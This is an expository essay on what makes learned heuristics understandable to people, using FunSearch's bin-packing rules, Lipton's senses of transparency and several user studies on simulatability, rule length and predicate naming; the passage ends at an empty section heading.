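# What makes a learned heuristic understandable to humans

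## Learned heuristics and the different senses of understanding them

A heuristic is a rule for deciding or estimating that works well enough in its usual setting but is not guaranteed to give the best answer. A doctor who sorts incoming patients by two or three signs uses one, and so does a removal firm that loads the largest boxes first. Lancaster University's reference entry *Heuristic* credits Herbert Simon with bringing the idea into the study of decision making, and distinguishes heuristics from algorithms and formal reasoning. That distinction no longer holds. *Simon's scissors* (2024), an article on how people find heuristics, counts computational algorithms as heuristics, along with proverbs and folk wisdom, and computer scientists routinely use the word for short programs that give decent answers to problems too hard to solve exactly.

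In *Heuristic decision making* (2011), the psychologists Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier define heuristics as efficient processes that ignore part of the information. They argue that only measurement can show how well a given heuristic performs, because the assumptions behind "rational" models often fail in practice. On the classical view, by contrast, saving effort by ignoring information must reduce accuracy.

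A learned heuristic is one found by training or automated search, whether it is stored in a network's weights or written out as a rule, formula or program. It can be used before anyone understands it. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve, its system for evolving programs with language models, had found a heuristic for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. After more than a year in production, the heuristic was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The announcement correctly lists interpretability and predictability as separate items among the advantages of the heuristic's human-readable code.

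### How a machine comes to learn one

The most familiar way to produce a learned heuristic is to train a neural network. The network computes its output from its input using a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts example by example to reduce the network's errors. The resulting heuristic exists only as these weights, so anyone who wants it in words has to reconstruct it and may get it wrong.

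Rule induction also starts from examples, but it produces a short, explicit rule. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) reproduce a decision tree, adapted from work by Leo Breiman and colleagues, that sorts heart-attack patients into high and low risk with at most three yes/no questions. Two of the questions are whether the patient is older than 62.5 and whether the patient has sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat. The tree doesn't use how far the patient's age is from 62.5, and it may stop after the first question. An explicit rule can also be a formula. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, cite a one-line formula that researchers obtained with simulation and machine learning. It uses two logarithms and the constant 870 to set the order in which a computing cluster runs its waiting jobs. Herrmann and Pallez find it readable but not easy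 to interpret.

A third route is to search over programs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system called FunSearch that does this. A person supplies a scoring procedure and a skeleton program with one function left open. The system takes two of the better versions of that function from its store and shows them, in order of score, to a language model, which writes a new version. The scoring procedure then runs the new version on sample problems. The system discards versions that crash or exceed their time limit and adds the others to the store. This cycle repeats on the order of a million times. The output is code whose text is itself the rule.

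### A running example: packing bins

Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of fixed capacity as possible. It is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds the minimum. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and each must be placed permanently before the next one is known.

The standard heuristic for bin packing is BestFit, which puts each item into the fullest bin that can take it and opens a new bin if none can (Albers, Khan and Ladewig, *Best Fit Bin Packing with Random Order Revisited*, 2020). BestFit does not always find the best packing, but Dósa and Sgall proved in 2014 that it never needs more than 1.7 times the optimal number of bins (cited in *The Art of Being Difficult*, 2026).

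Romera-Paredes and colleagues started FunSearch from BestFit and let it look for something better. One of their test settings has bins of capacity 150 and items with whole-number sizes between 20 and 100, all equally likely. The best program for this setting is a column of eleven conditions. Herrmann and Pallez showed that it comes down to a rule with two thresholds. Call the space that would remain in a bin after the item goes in the gap. Then:

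1. If some open bin would have a gap of at most about 7, use the one with the smallest gap.
2. Otherwise, use the earliest-opened bin that would have a gap of more than about 21.
3. Otherwise, open a new bin.

Suppose an item of 60 arrives while two bins are open, one with 75 units left and one with 100. BestFit puts the item in the fuller bin, leaving a gap of 15. The two-threshold rule rejects that bin because a gap of 15 is too large for its first step and too small for its second. It puts the item in the other bin, leaving a gap of 40. If the bin with 75 units left were the only one open, the two-threshold rule would start a new bin even though the item fits in the old one. With an item of 70 and both bins open, both heuristics would choose the bin with 75 units left, leaving a gap of 5.

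A reader can follow all of this and still find the choice of 40 over 15 odd, but it saves bins. Across 1,000 random sequences of 500 items, Herrmann and Pallez found that the FunSearch program and a two-threshold version of it each used an average of 2.0% fewer bins than BestFit. The two used the same number of bins on 68.8% of the sequences and differed by one bin on the rest.

On OR1, a standard set of twenty shorter sequences, BestFit uses 5.8% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the FunSearch program uses 5.3% more. In a more recent search method, *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), the language model runs its own experiments between scorings. The resulting programs average between 2.9% and 4.1% more on the same set, depending on the model.

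### Four claims about the same rule

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say their programs tend to be interpretable, meaning easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. Herrmann and Pallez use the word more strictly, requiring that a person grasp the motivation behind what a program does and be able to draw new knowledge from it. Much of this disagreement is about which ability counts as understanding. A person who claims to understand a heuristic might mean "I can run it", "I can foresee what it will do", "I learned it and now do better", or "I know why it works".

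Even with BestFit, a person can run the rule correctly and still be unable to foresee its result. Albers and colleagues give a list of seven items that, rescaled to bins of 150, has the sizes 54, 97, 51, 57, 42, 53 and 93. Anyone can work through it in a minute or two and find that BestFit uses four bins. If the third item is enlarged from 51 to 54, BestFit needs only three bins, where most people would expect four again, or perhaps five. The 51 fitted beside the 97, but the 54 does not, so it joins the first item instead. The 57 then opens a third bin, and the last three items fill the three bins exactly. Albers and colleagues also prove that enlarging an item cannot reduce the number of bins when every item is larger than a third of the capacity. In this list, only the 42 is smaller than that, and it is enough to make the reduction possible.

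Being able to predict what a heuristic will do need not improve a person's own work, because it doesn't show whether the heuristic suits that work. A warehouse worker might watch the two-threshold rule long enough to predict every placement. If her own consignments have 50 items each and she adopts the rule for them, she will probably do worse than with BestFit, because Herrmann and Pallez found that the FunSearch program performs worse than BestFit on average below about 90 items.

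A colleague of hers who is given consignments of 500 items and a card with the three steps on it can expect to use about 2% fewer bins than BestFit, provided he makes no mistakes, without knowing why. Whoever wrote the card need not have known either. Herrmann and Pallez tried many pairs of thresholds on random sequences and kept the pair that did best, 5 and 24, which beat BestFit by 2.7% on average. They do explain why such rules work, but they could have found the thresholds by trial and error without that explanation. If the colleague is told that items will now start at size 5 instead of 20, he has no grounds for deciding whether to keep his thresholds, move them or go back to BestFit. Understanding why a heuristic works means knowing what makes it succeed in its setting, and so being able to say when it will fail.

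Of the four claims, a later one can hold even when an earlier one does not. Herrmann and Pallez studied a second FunSearch program, for a different mix of items, and worked out the principle behind its success, yet their plain-language version differs noticeably from what the program does. An expert can know roughly why a heuristic works without being able to reproduce each of its choices.

### Transparency in Lipton's three senses

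Machine-learning researchers had terms for some of these senses of understanding before anyone used language models to search for bin-packing programs. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized papers for repeatedly calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished three senses in which a model might be transparent.

A model is simulatable as a whole if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might be described as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the procedure that produced the model. One can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution,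 but Lipton noted that nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem.

The two-threshold rule does well on the first two of Lipton's criteria. A person can run it with pencil and paper, and its parts are item sizes, free space and two limits on a gap. It fails the third, Lipton's algorithmic transparency, because FunSearch depends on random samples from a language model, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran it several times on some problems to get their best results. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) restates Lipton's division but uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean understanding how a finished model arrives at its output, a criterion the two-threshold rule easily meets.

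Of Lipton's senses of interpretability, only simulatability matches one of the four claims, that a person can run the rule. Every part of the two-threshold rule has a plain meaning, yet the preference for a gap of 40 over one of 15 remains unexplained, which suggests that decomposability does not amount to knowing why a heuristic works. Lipton's senses describe a model or its training, while three of the four claims also depend on what a person can anticipate, achieve or explain with the model's help. His main demand, that anyone who claims interpretability should first define it, still applies.

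A definition still leaves open who needs to understand the heuristic, for what purpose, and how quickly. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective, though he thinks the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude. He concludes that no type of model is inherently understandable, because an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also points out that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the path from its root to any one answer, so a person might easily trace a single decision without ever understanding the whole tree.

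The people who need to understand a heuristic also differ in what they need to know and how much time they have. Belle and Papantonis list data scientists who want to debug a model, risk analysts who challenge it before it goes into use, regulators who check its reliability and its effect on customers, and consumers who want to know how a decision about them was made. A consumer may need one decision traced, while a risk analyst needs to know where the model will fail. Somebody who places one item every ten seconds needs twenty minutes for a sequence of 120 items and nearly an hour and a half for 500. That is acceptable for an auditor checking one disputed packing but too slow for a packer with a lorry waiting.

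## Simulatability: working through the rule by hand

Lipton divides simulatability, the ability to run a rule by hand in reasonable time, into two subtypes. One depends on the total size of the rule, the other on how much computation a single input requires. For a plain formula the two coincide, since every term enters every answer. In a decision tree they differ, since a balanced tree with 20 questions on the path to each answer contains more than a million questions in all.

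Neither subtype has a fixed limit, and researchers often apply the label to a type of model without checking the particular model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares sixteen methods and lists decision trees and symbolic regression (an automated search for a formula) as simulatable, but linear regression as only decomposable. By Lipton's definition, a linear formula with three terms is easier to simulate than many trees. Billa and colleagues do track the size of their trees, and they concede that nobody can compare interpretability consistently and objectively across model types.

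Simulatability has a second meaning in research on explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes it as how well someone can predict a model's outputs after being given explanations of the model. This is predictability, since the person need not work through any steps.

### With the rule in view, or from memory

Lipton's test lets the person consult the rule while working through it. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a forum post for researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), proposes a closed-book version called theory simulatability. A person studies a description of the algorithm for a few hours and must then carry it out from memory with a pen and blank paper. There is no time limit on the calculation.

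The post's main example is Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves in a game by trying many possible continuations and exploring the promising ones further. Working through one move by hand might take a very long time, but someone who has learned the procedure knows what to do at every step. A large neural network fails the closed-book test because nobody can memorize its weights.

The post argues for a new test because the open-book one seems to exclude every program that outperforms people. A person who could run such a program by hand would play as well as it does. A commenter replied that training might discover a very simple rule that nobody had thought of, which would be both superhuman and easy to run. The two-threshold rule for packing bins comes close to this, because it beats the standard heuristic on long sequences and a packer can follow it from a card.

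Other commenters pointed out that a large decision tree fails the closed-book test for the same reason a network does. One suggested that the test is really about compressibility, meaning how short a description of the algorithm can be, and eventually settled on a measure called Kt complexity. For every program that produces the required result, add the program's length to the logarithm of its running time, and take the smallest total:

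Kt = min (length + log time)

With base-2 logarithms, doubling the running time adds only as much to the measure as lengthening the program by one bit. The measure therefore penalizes long descriptions far more than long calculations, and so does the closed-book test.

### What happens when people try

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people recruited online to run models by hand. They analysed the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a small neural network. The models came from invented data with two to five inputs, so subject knowledge could not help. For the regression and the network, participants filled in the blanks on a worksheet that set out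 each multiplication and addition.

After answering yes or no for one input, participants answered again for a slightly changed input. They could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would score about 50% on either task.

| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
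| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

These scores overstate how many participants worked through the models, since a guess could also be right. If everyone who lost track guessed, only about 54% actually worked through the tree, 27% the regression and 20% the network. The difference between the regression and the network on the original input was not statistically significant, perhaps because the two worksheets looked similar. On the changed input, participants given the network did no better than chance.

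Slack and colleagues also wanted to predict these results without a new experiment each time, so they counted the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on a given input. In one of their trees, reaching an answer at depth 5 took 17 operations and reaching one at depth 10 took 32, or about three for each extra branch. Participants took longer as the count rose, and some needed more than half an hour for a network. Accuracy clearly fell as the count rose for trees, but showed no clear trend for the other two models.

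Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which suggests a limit of around 100 operations. But the experiment included no tree or regression of that length, so the cause may be the kind of arithmetic a network requires rather than the number of steps.

### Running a formula and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can run a model by hand notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. All saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each one and essentially the same predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two of the facts or all eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden.

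The two-fact formula is easy to work out by hand: $350,000 for each bathroom, plus $1,000 for each square foot, minus $260,000. In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who could see the two-fact formula guessed the model's predictions best, while those who could see the eight-fact formula did worse than those who saw no formula.

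Despite this advantage, when pricing ordinary apartments, people with the visible two-fact formula followed the model no more closely than people with the hidden eight-fact one. Everyone would have done better on average by accepting the model's predictions.

The last apartment in the test was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too high because it adds the same amount for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who could not. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's.

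The second experiment repeated the first with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels and produced the same pattern. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with a visible formula then corrected its mistakes as well as the others did. In the fourth, which used only the two-fact model, participants with a visible formula were again worse at correcting its mistakes, unless they also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms.

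Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula's details distracted people from the apartment itself. They also considered whether people who had just worked out the model's high price became attached to that price. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect still appeared in the fourth experiment, which didn't ask people to guess the model's prediction.

The formula did help the researchers find the mistake. They designed the peculiar apartments after reading the formula and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. Being able to run a rule may help someone who is looking for its failures but do little for a layperson who is busy pricing apartments.

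A pilot for the third experiment also gives a hint about closed-book simulation. Before seeing the model's prediction for the next apartment, people who had seen the two-fact formula on earlier apartments made first estimates closer to that prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these people had learned how much a bathroom and a square foot each added to the predicted price.

### Measuring simulatability without people

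Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tried to evaluate interpretability without them in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They studied policies, which are rules that choose an action from the current state of a game or a simulated robot. They trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate expert neural networks. These policies were linear formulas, decision trees, oblique trees and neural networks much smaller than the experts. Each question in an oblique tree concerns a weighted sum instead of a single quantity.

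Kohler and colleagues then "unfolded" each policy into plain Python code with every operation written out in sequence. They measured how long the program took to choose one action and how many bytes it occupied. Time stands in for the work of computing a single answer and size for the work of reading the whole rule, matching Lipton's two subtypes. Unfolding was essential because, when the operations stayed hidden inside library code, policies of the same type scored almost alike even if one had many times more parameters.

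One of their unfolded programs steers the car in Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With *p* for the car's position and *v* for its velocity, the program computes three scores:

- push left: 0.969*p* − 30.830*v* + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205*p* + 22.592*v* − 0.63
- push right: −0.763*p* + 8.237*v* + 0.054

The program chooses the action with the highest score, which anyone with a calculator can work out in a minute. When the car is near the valley floor, at *p* = −0.5, and moving right at 0.02, the three actions score −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the program pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the program pushes left.

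On Mountain Car and other classic control tasks, tree policies ran faster than networks, but a network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The type of policy that offered the best compromise between simplicity and performance varied by task. It was a network in the game Lunar Lander and a tree in Pong.

Kohler and colleagues defend their measures by showing that they lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, such as that people find trees easier than formulas and networks. This checks the ranking of model types, but it doesn't establish how long a person would take to work through any particular policy. A processor multiplies by 30.830 about as fast as it multiplies by 2, while a person takes longer. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) distinguishes a model's formal properties, which researchers can establish by proof or calculation,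 from claims that people can predict or correct its behaviour, which require a study of people. The size of a program in bytes is a formal property, but finding out whether a nurse can run the program on a ward requires testing it with nurses.

### Three hard cases

Suppose two bins are open and someone writes a table of what the two-threshold rule would do in every possible situation. Item sizes run from 20 to 100, and each open bin has between 0 and 130 units free, so the table needs 81 × 131 × 131 rows, or about 1.4 million. A clerk using the table makes exactly the same placements as a clerk using the rule. If the rows are sorted, the clerk can find the right one in at most 21 comparisons, but reading the whole table at one row a second would take 16 days without a break.

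The table passes the test for computing one answer but fails the tests for reading the whole rule and running it from memory. The clerk might use the table for years without noticing that the rule never leaves a gap of between 7 and 21. Simulatability therefore depends on how a rule is written as well as what it does.

*Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's view that a person understands something better the more information about it they can generate from a given amount they have stored. On this account, the table falls short because it stores one row for every answer it gives, whereas the three steps generate all 1.4 million answers and also cover any number of open bins. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) gives a similar example from tic-tac-toe. The game can unfold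 in 255,168 ways, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play.

The second case compares a deep tree with a tiny network. The tree contains about a million yes/no questions and asks 20 of them for each answer. The network has two inputs, three intermediate nodes and one output, defined by 13 numbers. Someone who needs a single answer will probably prefer the tree, which requires no arithmetic. At the rate Slack and colleagues observed, its 20 questions amount to about 62 operations, well below the level at which their participants' performance broke down. Someone who has to approve the entire rule can at least read the network. But their participants could not tell how changing an input would affect a small network's output, even with all their working in front of them, so a person may not understand a rule even when it is short enough to read in full.

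The third case is a clerk who computes a large network on paper. If the network has 10 million weights and the clerk spends ten seconds multiplying and adding for each one, a single answer takes about 14 years of full-time work. As one commenter on the forum post observed, a person with enough time and paper can simulate any program that runs on a computer, so every program would count as simulatable if the definition didn't include the words "in reasonable time".

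The time limit excludes this clerk but doesn't explain what the clerk is missing. A clerk who worked a million times faster would finish in under two minutes and would know no more about why the network called a picture a cat. Lillicrap and Kording likewise report that they can inspect every weight and operation of a trained network, yet neither they nor anyone they know feels they grasp how it works.

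### Is being able to run a rule enough?

The case for treating simulatability as sufficient for understanding can be set out in three premises:

1. To understand a rule is to know how it gets from inputs to outputs.
2. A person who can carry out every step on an input knows how the rule gets from that input to its output.
3. A person who can do this for any input, in reasonable time, has nothing left to learn about how the rule gets from inputs to outputs.

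By this argument, anyone who can simulate a rule understands it. This is appealing for short rules, because a person who works through one by hand follows the mechanism itself and doesn't depend on someone else's account of it.

The table and the fast clerk both count against simulatability as a test of understanding, because each clerk can give the rule's answer for any input but could not describe the rule's behaviour in general. A defender can answer that both clerks are cheating, and that a person should have to hold the whole rule in mind and run it from memory, which neither clerk does.

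The Mountain Car program still passes, because a determined person could memorize its nine numbers in an afternoon. That person could then compute hundreds of actions correctly without noticing that, near the valley floor, the program pushes the car whichever way it is already moving unless the car is almost still. This fact concerns how the rule gets from inputs to outputs, so the third premise is false even for a rule this short.

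Results from complexity theory support the same conclusion. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) ranks types of model by how much computation it takes to explain why a model classified an input as it did. By that measure, linear models and trees are easier to interpret than neural networks. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) applies the same approach to ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models. Running two linear models takes roughly twice the work of running one. But combining just two makes some questions intractable in general, such as finding the smallest change to the input that would alter the output, meaning that no known method can answer them efficiently for large inputs. Someone could therefore run such a pair easily and still have no practical way to tell a rejected loan applicant the smallest change that would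 have led to approval.

The best reply is that running a rule may not amount to understanding it, but it lets a person experiment freely. Anyone who tries the Mountain Car program with the car moving left and then right will soon see the pattern. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used their price formula this way when they looked for apartments it would misprice. Their participants had the same formula but failed to notice when an apartment was strange, and knowing the formula could not have helped them notice. This reply seems right, but it concedes that simulatability is only an opportunity to understand, and the experiments suggest that many people will not take it unprompted.

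### Is it necessary?

Simulatability is not necessary for understanding a procedure. Programmers understand Monte Carlo tree search well enough to write it, repair it and say what each part is for, although a full search during a serious game would take far too long to work through by hand.

A defender of simulatability can reply that these programmers have run the procedure on a smaller problem. Someone who has worked through a search for one move of tic-tac-toe has met every kind of step in a Go search. The Go search is impossible by hand because it repeats those steps too many times, and the closed-book test allows unlimited repetition. On this reply, understanding a procedure requires being able to simulate it on some small case, which is a weaker demand than Lipton's but still excludes a large network.

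Partial understanding is harder for a defender of simulatability to accommodate. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a person can interpret individual components of a model without understanding the whole. In a linear formula, one can read a single weight as the effect of one feature, even when the formula has too many terms to add up comfortably by hand. The survey also notes that formulas with hundreds of features and complex interactions are no longer easy to interpret. Lipton adds that human beings have none of the forms of transparency he describes. Nobody can step through a colleague's brain, yet people claim, often with some justification, to understand why a colleague made a decision.

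Physics provides a stronger example. Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, but temperature and pressure are enough for accurate predictions. A defender of simulatability might say that the physicist is working through a different and much shorter rule by hand, the gas law. The defender would then be conceding that the physicist simulates a description of the system rather than the mechanism itself, and a description can be wrong.

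Some learned heuristics may have no short description that a person could work through. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the comparison with a gas applies to brains, since the atoms of a gas are interchangeable while each brain cell may be unique. They also expect networks that match human performance to be hard to compress, because most of the information in them comes from a complicated world. They note that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that even those compressed versions meant nothing to a human reader. They accept that people may one day find ways to understand systems that have no compact description, but they think any meaningful understanding so far has required one.

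## Length, names and familiar concepts

The shortest description is not always the clearest, even if understanding something complicated requires a compact description, as Lillicrap and Kording think. Many programs that learn rules rely on the assumption that shorter is clearer. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) cites a system designed to maximize comprehensibility by minimizing the number of rules and conditions. It also cites a counterexample from the cartoonist Randall Munroe, who imagined directions telling a driver to take every left turn except those leading onto a prime-numbered highway or a street named after a president. These directions fit on one line but are hard to follow, because the driver would have to check for prime numbers at every junction.

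### Length against other kinds of complexity

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested which features of a written rule slow people down. They wrote decision sets, which are collections of independent if–then rules, about the tastes and illnesses of imaginary aliens, so that prior knowledge could not help. In an example from their longer report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), an alien wants either spices or both vegetables and grains if it is calm, or if it is nodding and the weather is sunny. Spices would suit an alien that is nodding on a sunny day, but vegetables alone would not.

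One experiment varied the length of the decision set, which had 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each conclusion. Another varied the number of "cognitive chunks", combinations of conditions that can recur in the set. In some versions, each chunk had a name and a definition, while in others it was written out in full wherever it was needed. The last varied how often the conditions that applied to the alien appeared in the set. Lage and colleagues ran each experiment once with foods and once with medicines. Participants worked out a recommendation, checked one they were given, or decided whether changing one observation would make a recommendation right or wrong.

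Of the 900 people recruited, 367 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis. Their instructions put accuracy first and speed second, and none of the three kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The differences appeared in the time people took to reach a correct answer:

| Change to the decision set | Extra time, medicines | Extra time, foods |
|---|---|---|
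| One more chunk | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| Naming the chunks instead of writing them out | 13.0 s | 7.9 s |
| One more term in each conclusion | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

New concepts slowed people down the most. Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added less than 10. Length had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two domains, and repetition had no significant effect in either. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed observation than to work out a recommendation.

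Lage and colleagues had expected names to save time. They suggest that separate definitions may make a decision set harder to scan, or that people would rather work through one long line than two short ones. Participants also had no chance to get used to the names, because the terms were shuffled between questions. Each combination of settings had only one decision set, written by hand, so some of the differences may come from quirks of particular sets.

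In mathematical formulas, the kind of operation matters more than the number of symbols. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, gave 334 people eight questions each about randomly generated formulas. Half of the questions asked for a formula's output or graph, and half asked how it behaves as one variable changes, for example whether it stays within bounds. Virgolin and colleagues grouped similar formulas, multiplied each group's share of correct answers by its average confidence, and fitted a formula to the results:

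score = 79.1 − 0.2*s* − 0.5*o* − 3.4*f* − 4.5*c*

Here *s* is the total number of variables, constants and operations, and *o* is the number of operations. *f* counts the operations outside basic arithmetic, such as cosines and powers, and *c* counts how often one of these acts directly on the result of another. A higher score means an easier formula.

One formula from the survey is (5*x* + 1) / cos(*y* − 3.14). It has two variables, three constants and five operations, so *s* = 10 and *o* = 5. The cosine is its only operation outside basic arithmetic, so *f* = 1 and *c* = 0. The score is 79.1 − 2.0 − 2.5 − 3.4 = 71.2. Another formula, 5 × (sin(*x* − 3.14))^0.5, is shorter, with *s* = 8 and *o* = 4. But it takes a power of a sine, so *f* = 2 and *c* = 1, and it scores only 64.2. Adding "+ 3" to a formula lowers the score by 0.9 points, while applying a sine to a cosine lowers it by 8.6.

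The fitted formula is a rough guide. It accounts for about half of the variation in 73 data points, and it doesn't distinguish awkward numbers from simple ones, because the constants in the survey were whole numbers up to 10, 3.14 or 6.28. For example, the "push left" formula from the Mountain Car program, 0.969*p* − 30.830*v* + 0.575, scores 75.3, the same as 2*p* − 3*v* + 1. *Human knowledge models*, an article on rules that people can evaluate in their heads, excludes ordinary linear regression because of its decimal multiplications. It allows at most four yes/no variables and four logical operators, based on research into memory and mental calculation.

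Virgolin and colleagues also used their score to guide an automated search for formulas. Compared with a search that minimized length, it often found slightly longer formulas with fewer operations outside basic arithmetic. These formulas usually fitted the data better. The researchers judged by eye that they were also easier to interpret, but did not run a second survey to check.

### Why people may prefer the longer rule

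People may also like a rule for reasons unrelated to how well they can use it. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a rule more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. They tested plausibility by showing paid online workers 158 pairs of machine-learned rules, each with a short rule and a longer one that covered a similar number of cases. In one pair, the longer rule classified a mushroom as edible based on its gills, stalk, ring and spores, and the shorter one used only its smell.

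Across 1,002 judgments, the workers showed no preference for shorter rules. They tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms and about the quality of life in cities, where the rank correlations between length and preference were 0.37 and 0.20. Length made no significant difference for rules about traffic accidents and films.

A longer rule can describe something more fully. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that "it has a trunk" is enough to identify an elephant but doesn't describe its size, grey skin, tusks or big ears. They cite a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected decision-tree rules as too short and preferred explanations based on all the attributes. They also cite Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), who found that students rated larger models as more understandable when the subject was employment, which was familiar to them, but smaller models when it was contact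 lenses, which they knew less about.

Part of the preference for longer rules may come from misreading the word "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other, so someone who reads a rule this way will think each extra condition adds cases, when it rules some out. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with workers who had passed questions on the logical meaning of "and". The preference disappeared for rules about cities, and the correlation for mushrooms fell to 0.28. But the extra questions also excluded far more people, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

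Longer rules may still be harder to use. When Huysmans and colleagues (2011) had people work with models of different sizes, larger models led to less accurate, slower and less confident answers. A doctor could find a rule with six conditions more convincing than one with two and still make more mistakes with it. Plausibility is also a poor guide to reliability. When Fürnkranz and colleagues told workers how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered, the workers favoured rules that were right more often but gave no significant weight to the number of films.

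### Names that people recognize

A rule may be hard to follow because its terms mean nothing to the reader. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, studied this with short logic programs about family relations. They defined a program's comprehensibility as how accurately people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. This is operational comprehensibility, although in their experiment the program was shown again when the questions began. In plain English, one of the programs has these three lines:

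1. X is p of Y if X is p1 of some Z and that Z is p1 of Y.
2. X is p1 of Y if X is the father of Y.
3. X is p1 of Y if X is the mother of Y.

The last two lines show that p1 means "parent", so p in the first line means "grandparent".

Logicians call the name of a relation or property a predicate. Muggleton and colleagues call a predicate public if everyone in the intended audience already knows it, as with "father" and "mother", and private otherwise, as with "p" and "p1". An invented predicate, such as p1 here, is one that the learned program defines because it was missing from the system's background knowledge. Without p1, the program needs four lines, one for each combination of father and mother.

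The participants were 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in logic programming. They answered seven questions about each of four relations and tried to name each relation. Some saw "father" and "mother", while others saw "q1" and "q2" and two-letter codes for the people. Those who named a relation correctly scored higher than those who gave a wrong name:

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their average score out of 7 | Average score with a wrong name |
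|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

This is a correlation, and students who are good at logic would probably do better at both tasks. Muggleton and colleagues also asked some students to name the relation before the questions and others afterwards, and naming first did not raise scores in general. That counts against the idea that looking for a name helps, but finding the right one may still help. In a pilot study, some students wrote meaningful names next to the private ones before answering, without being asked.

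The comparison of public and private names is better evidence of cause and effect, because the experiment controlled which names each student saw. Average scores were higher with public names for all four relations, but the difference was statistically significant only for "grandfather", where it was about 1.5 points.

Invented predicates helped less than their effect on length would suggest. For "great-grandparent", the invented predicate p1 shortens the program from eight lines to three. The only sign that this helped was a statistically non-significant gain of about 1.6 points among students who saw private names and had not yet been asked to name the relation. "Ancestor" takes only four lines but had the lowest scores. Its definition refers to itself, since a parent of someone's ancestor is also that person's ancestor. Tiredness may also have contributed, because "ancestor" came last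 in the test.

### The human window

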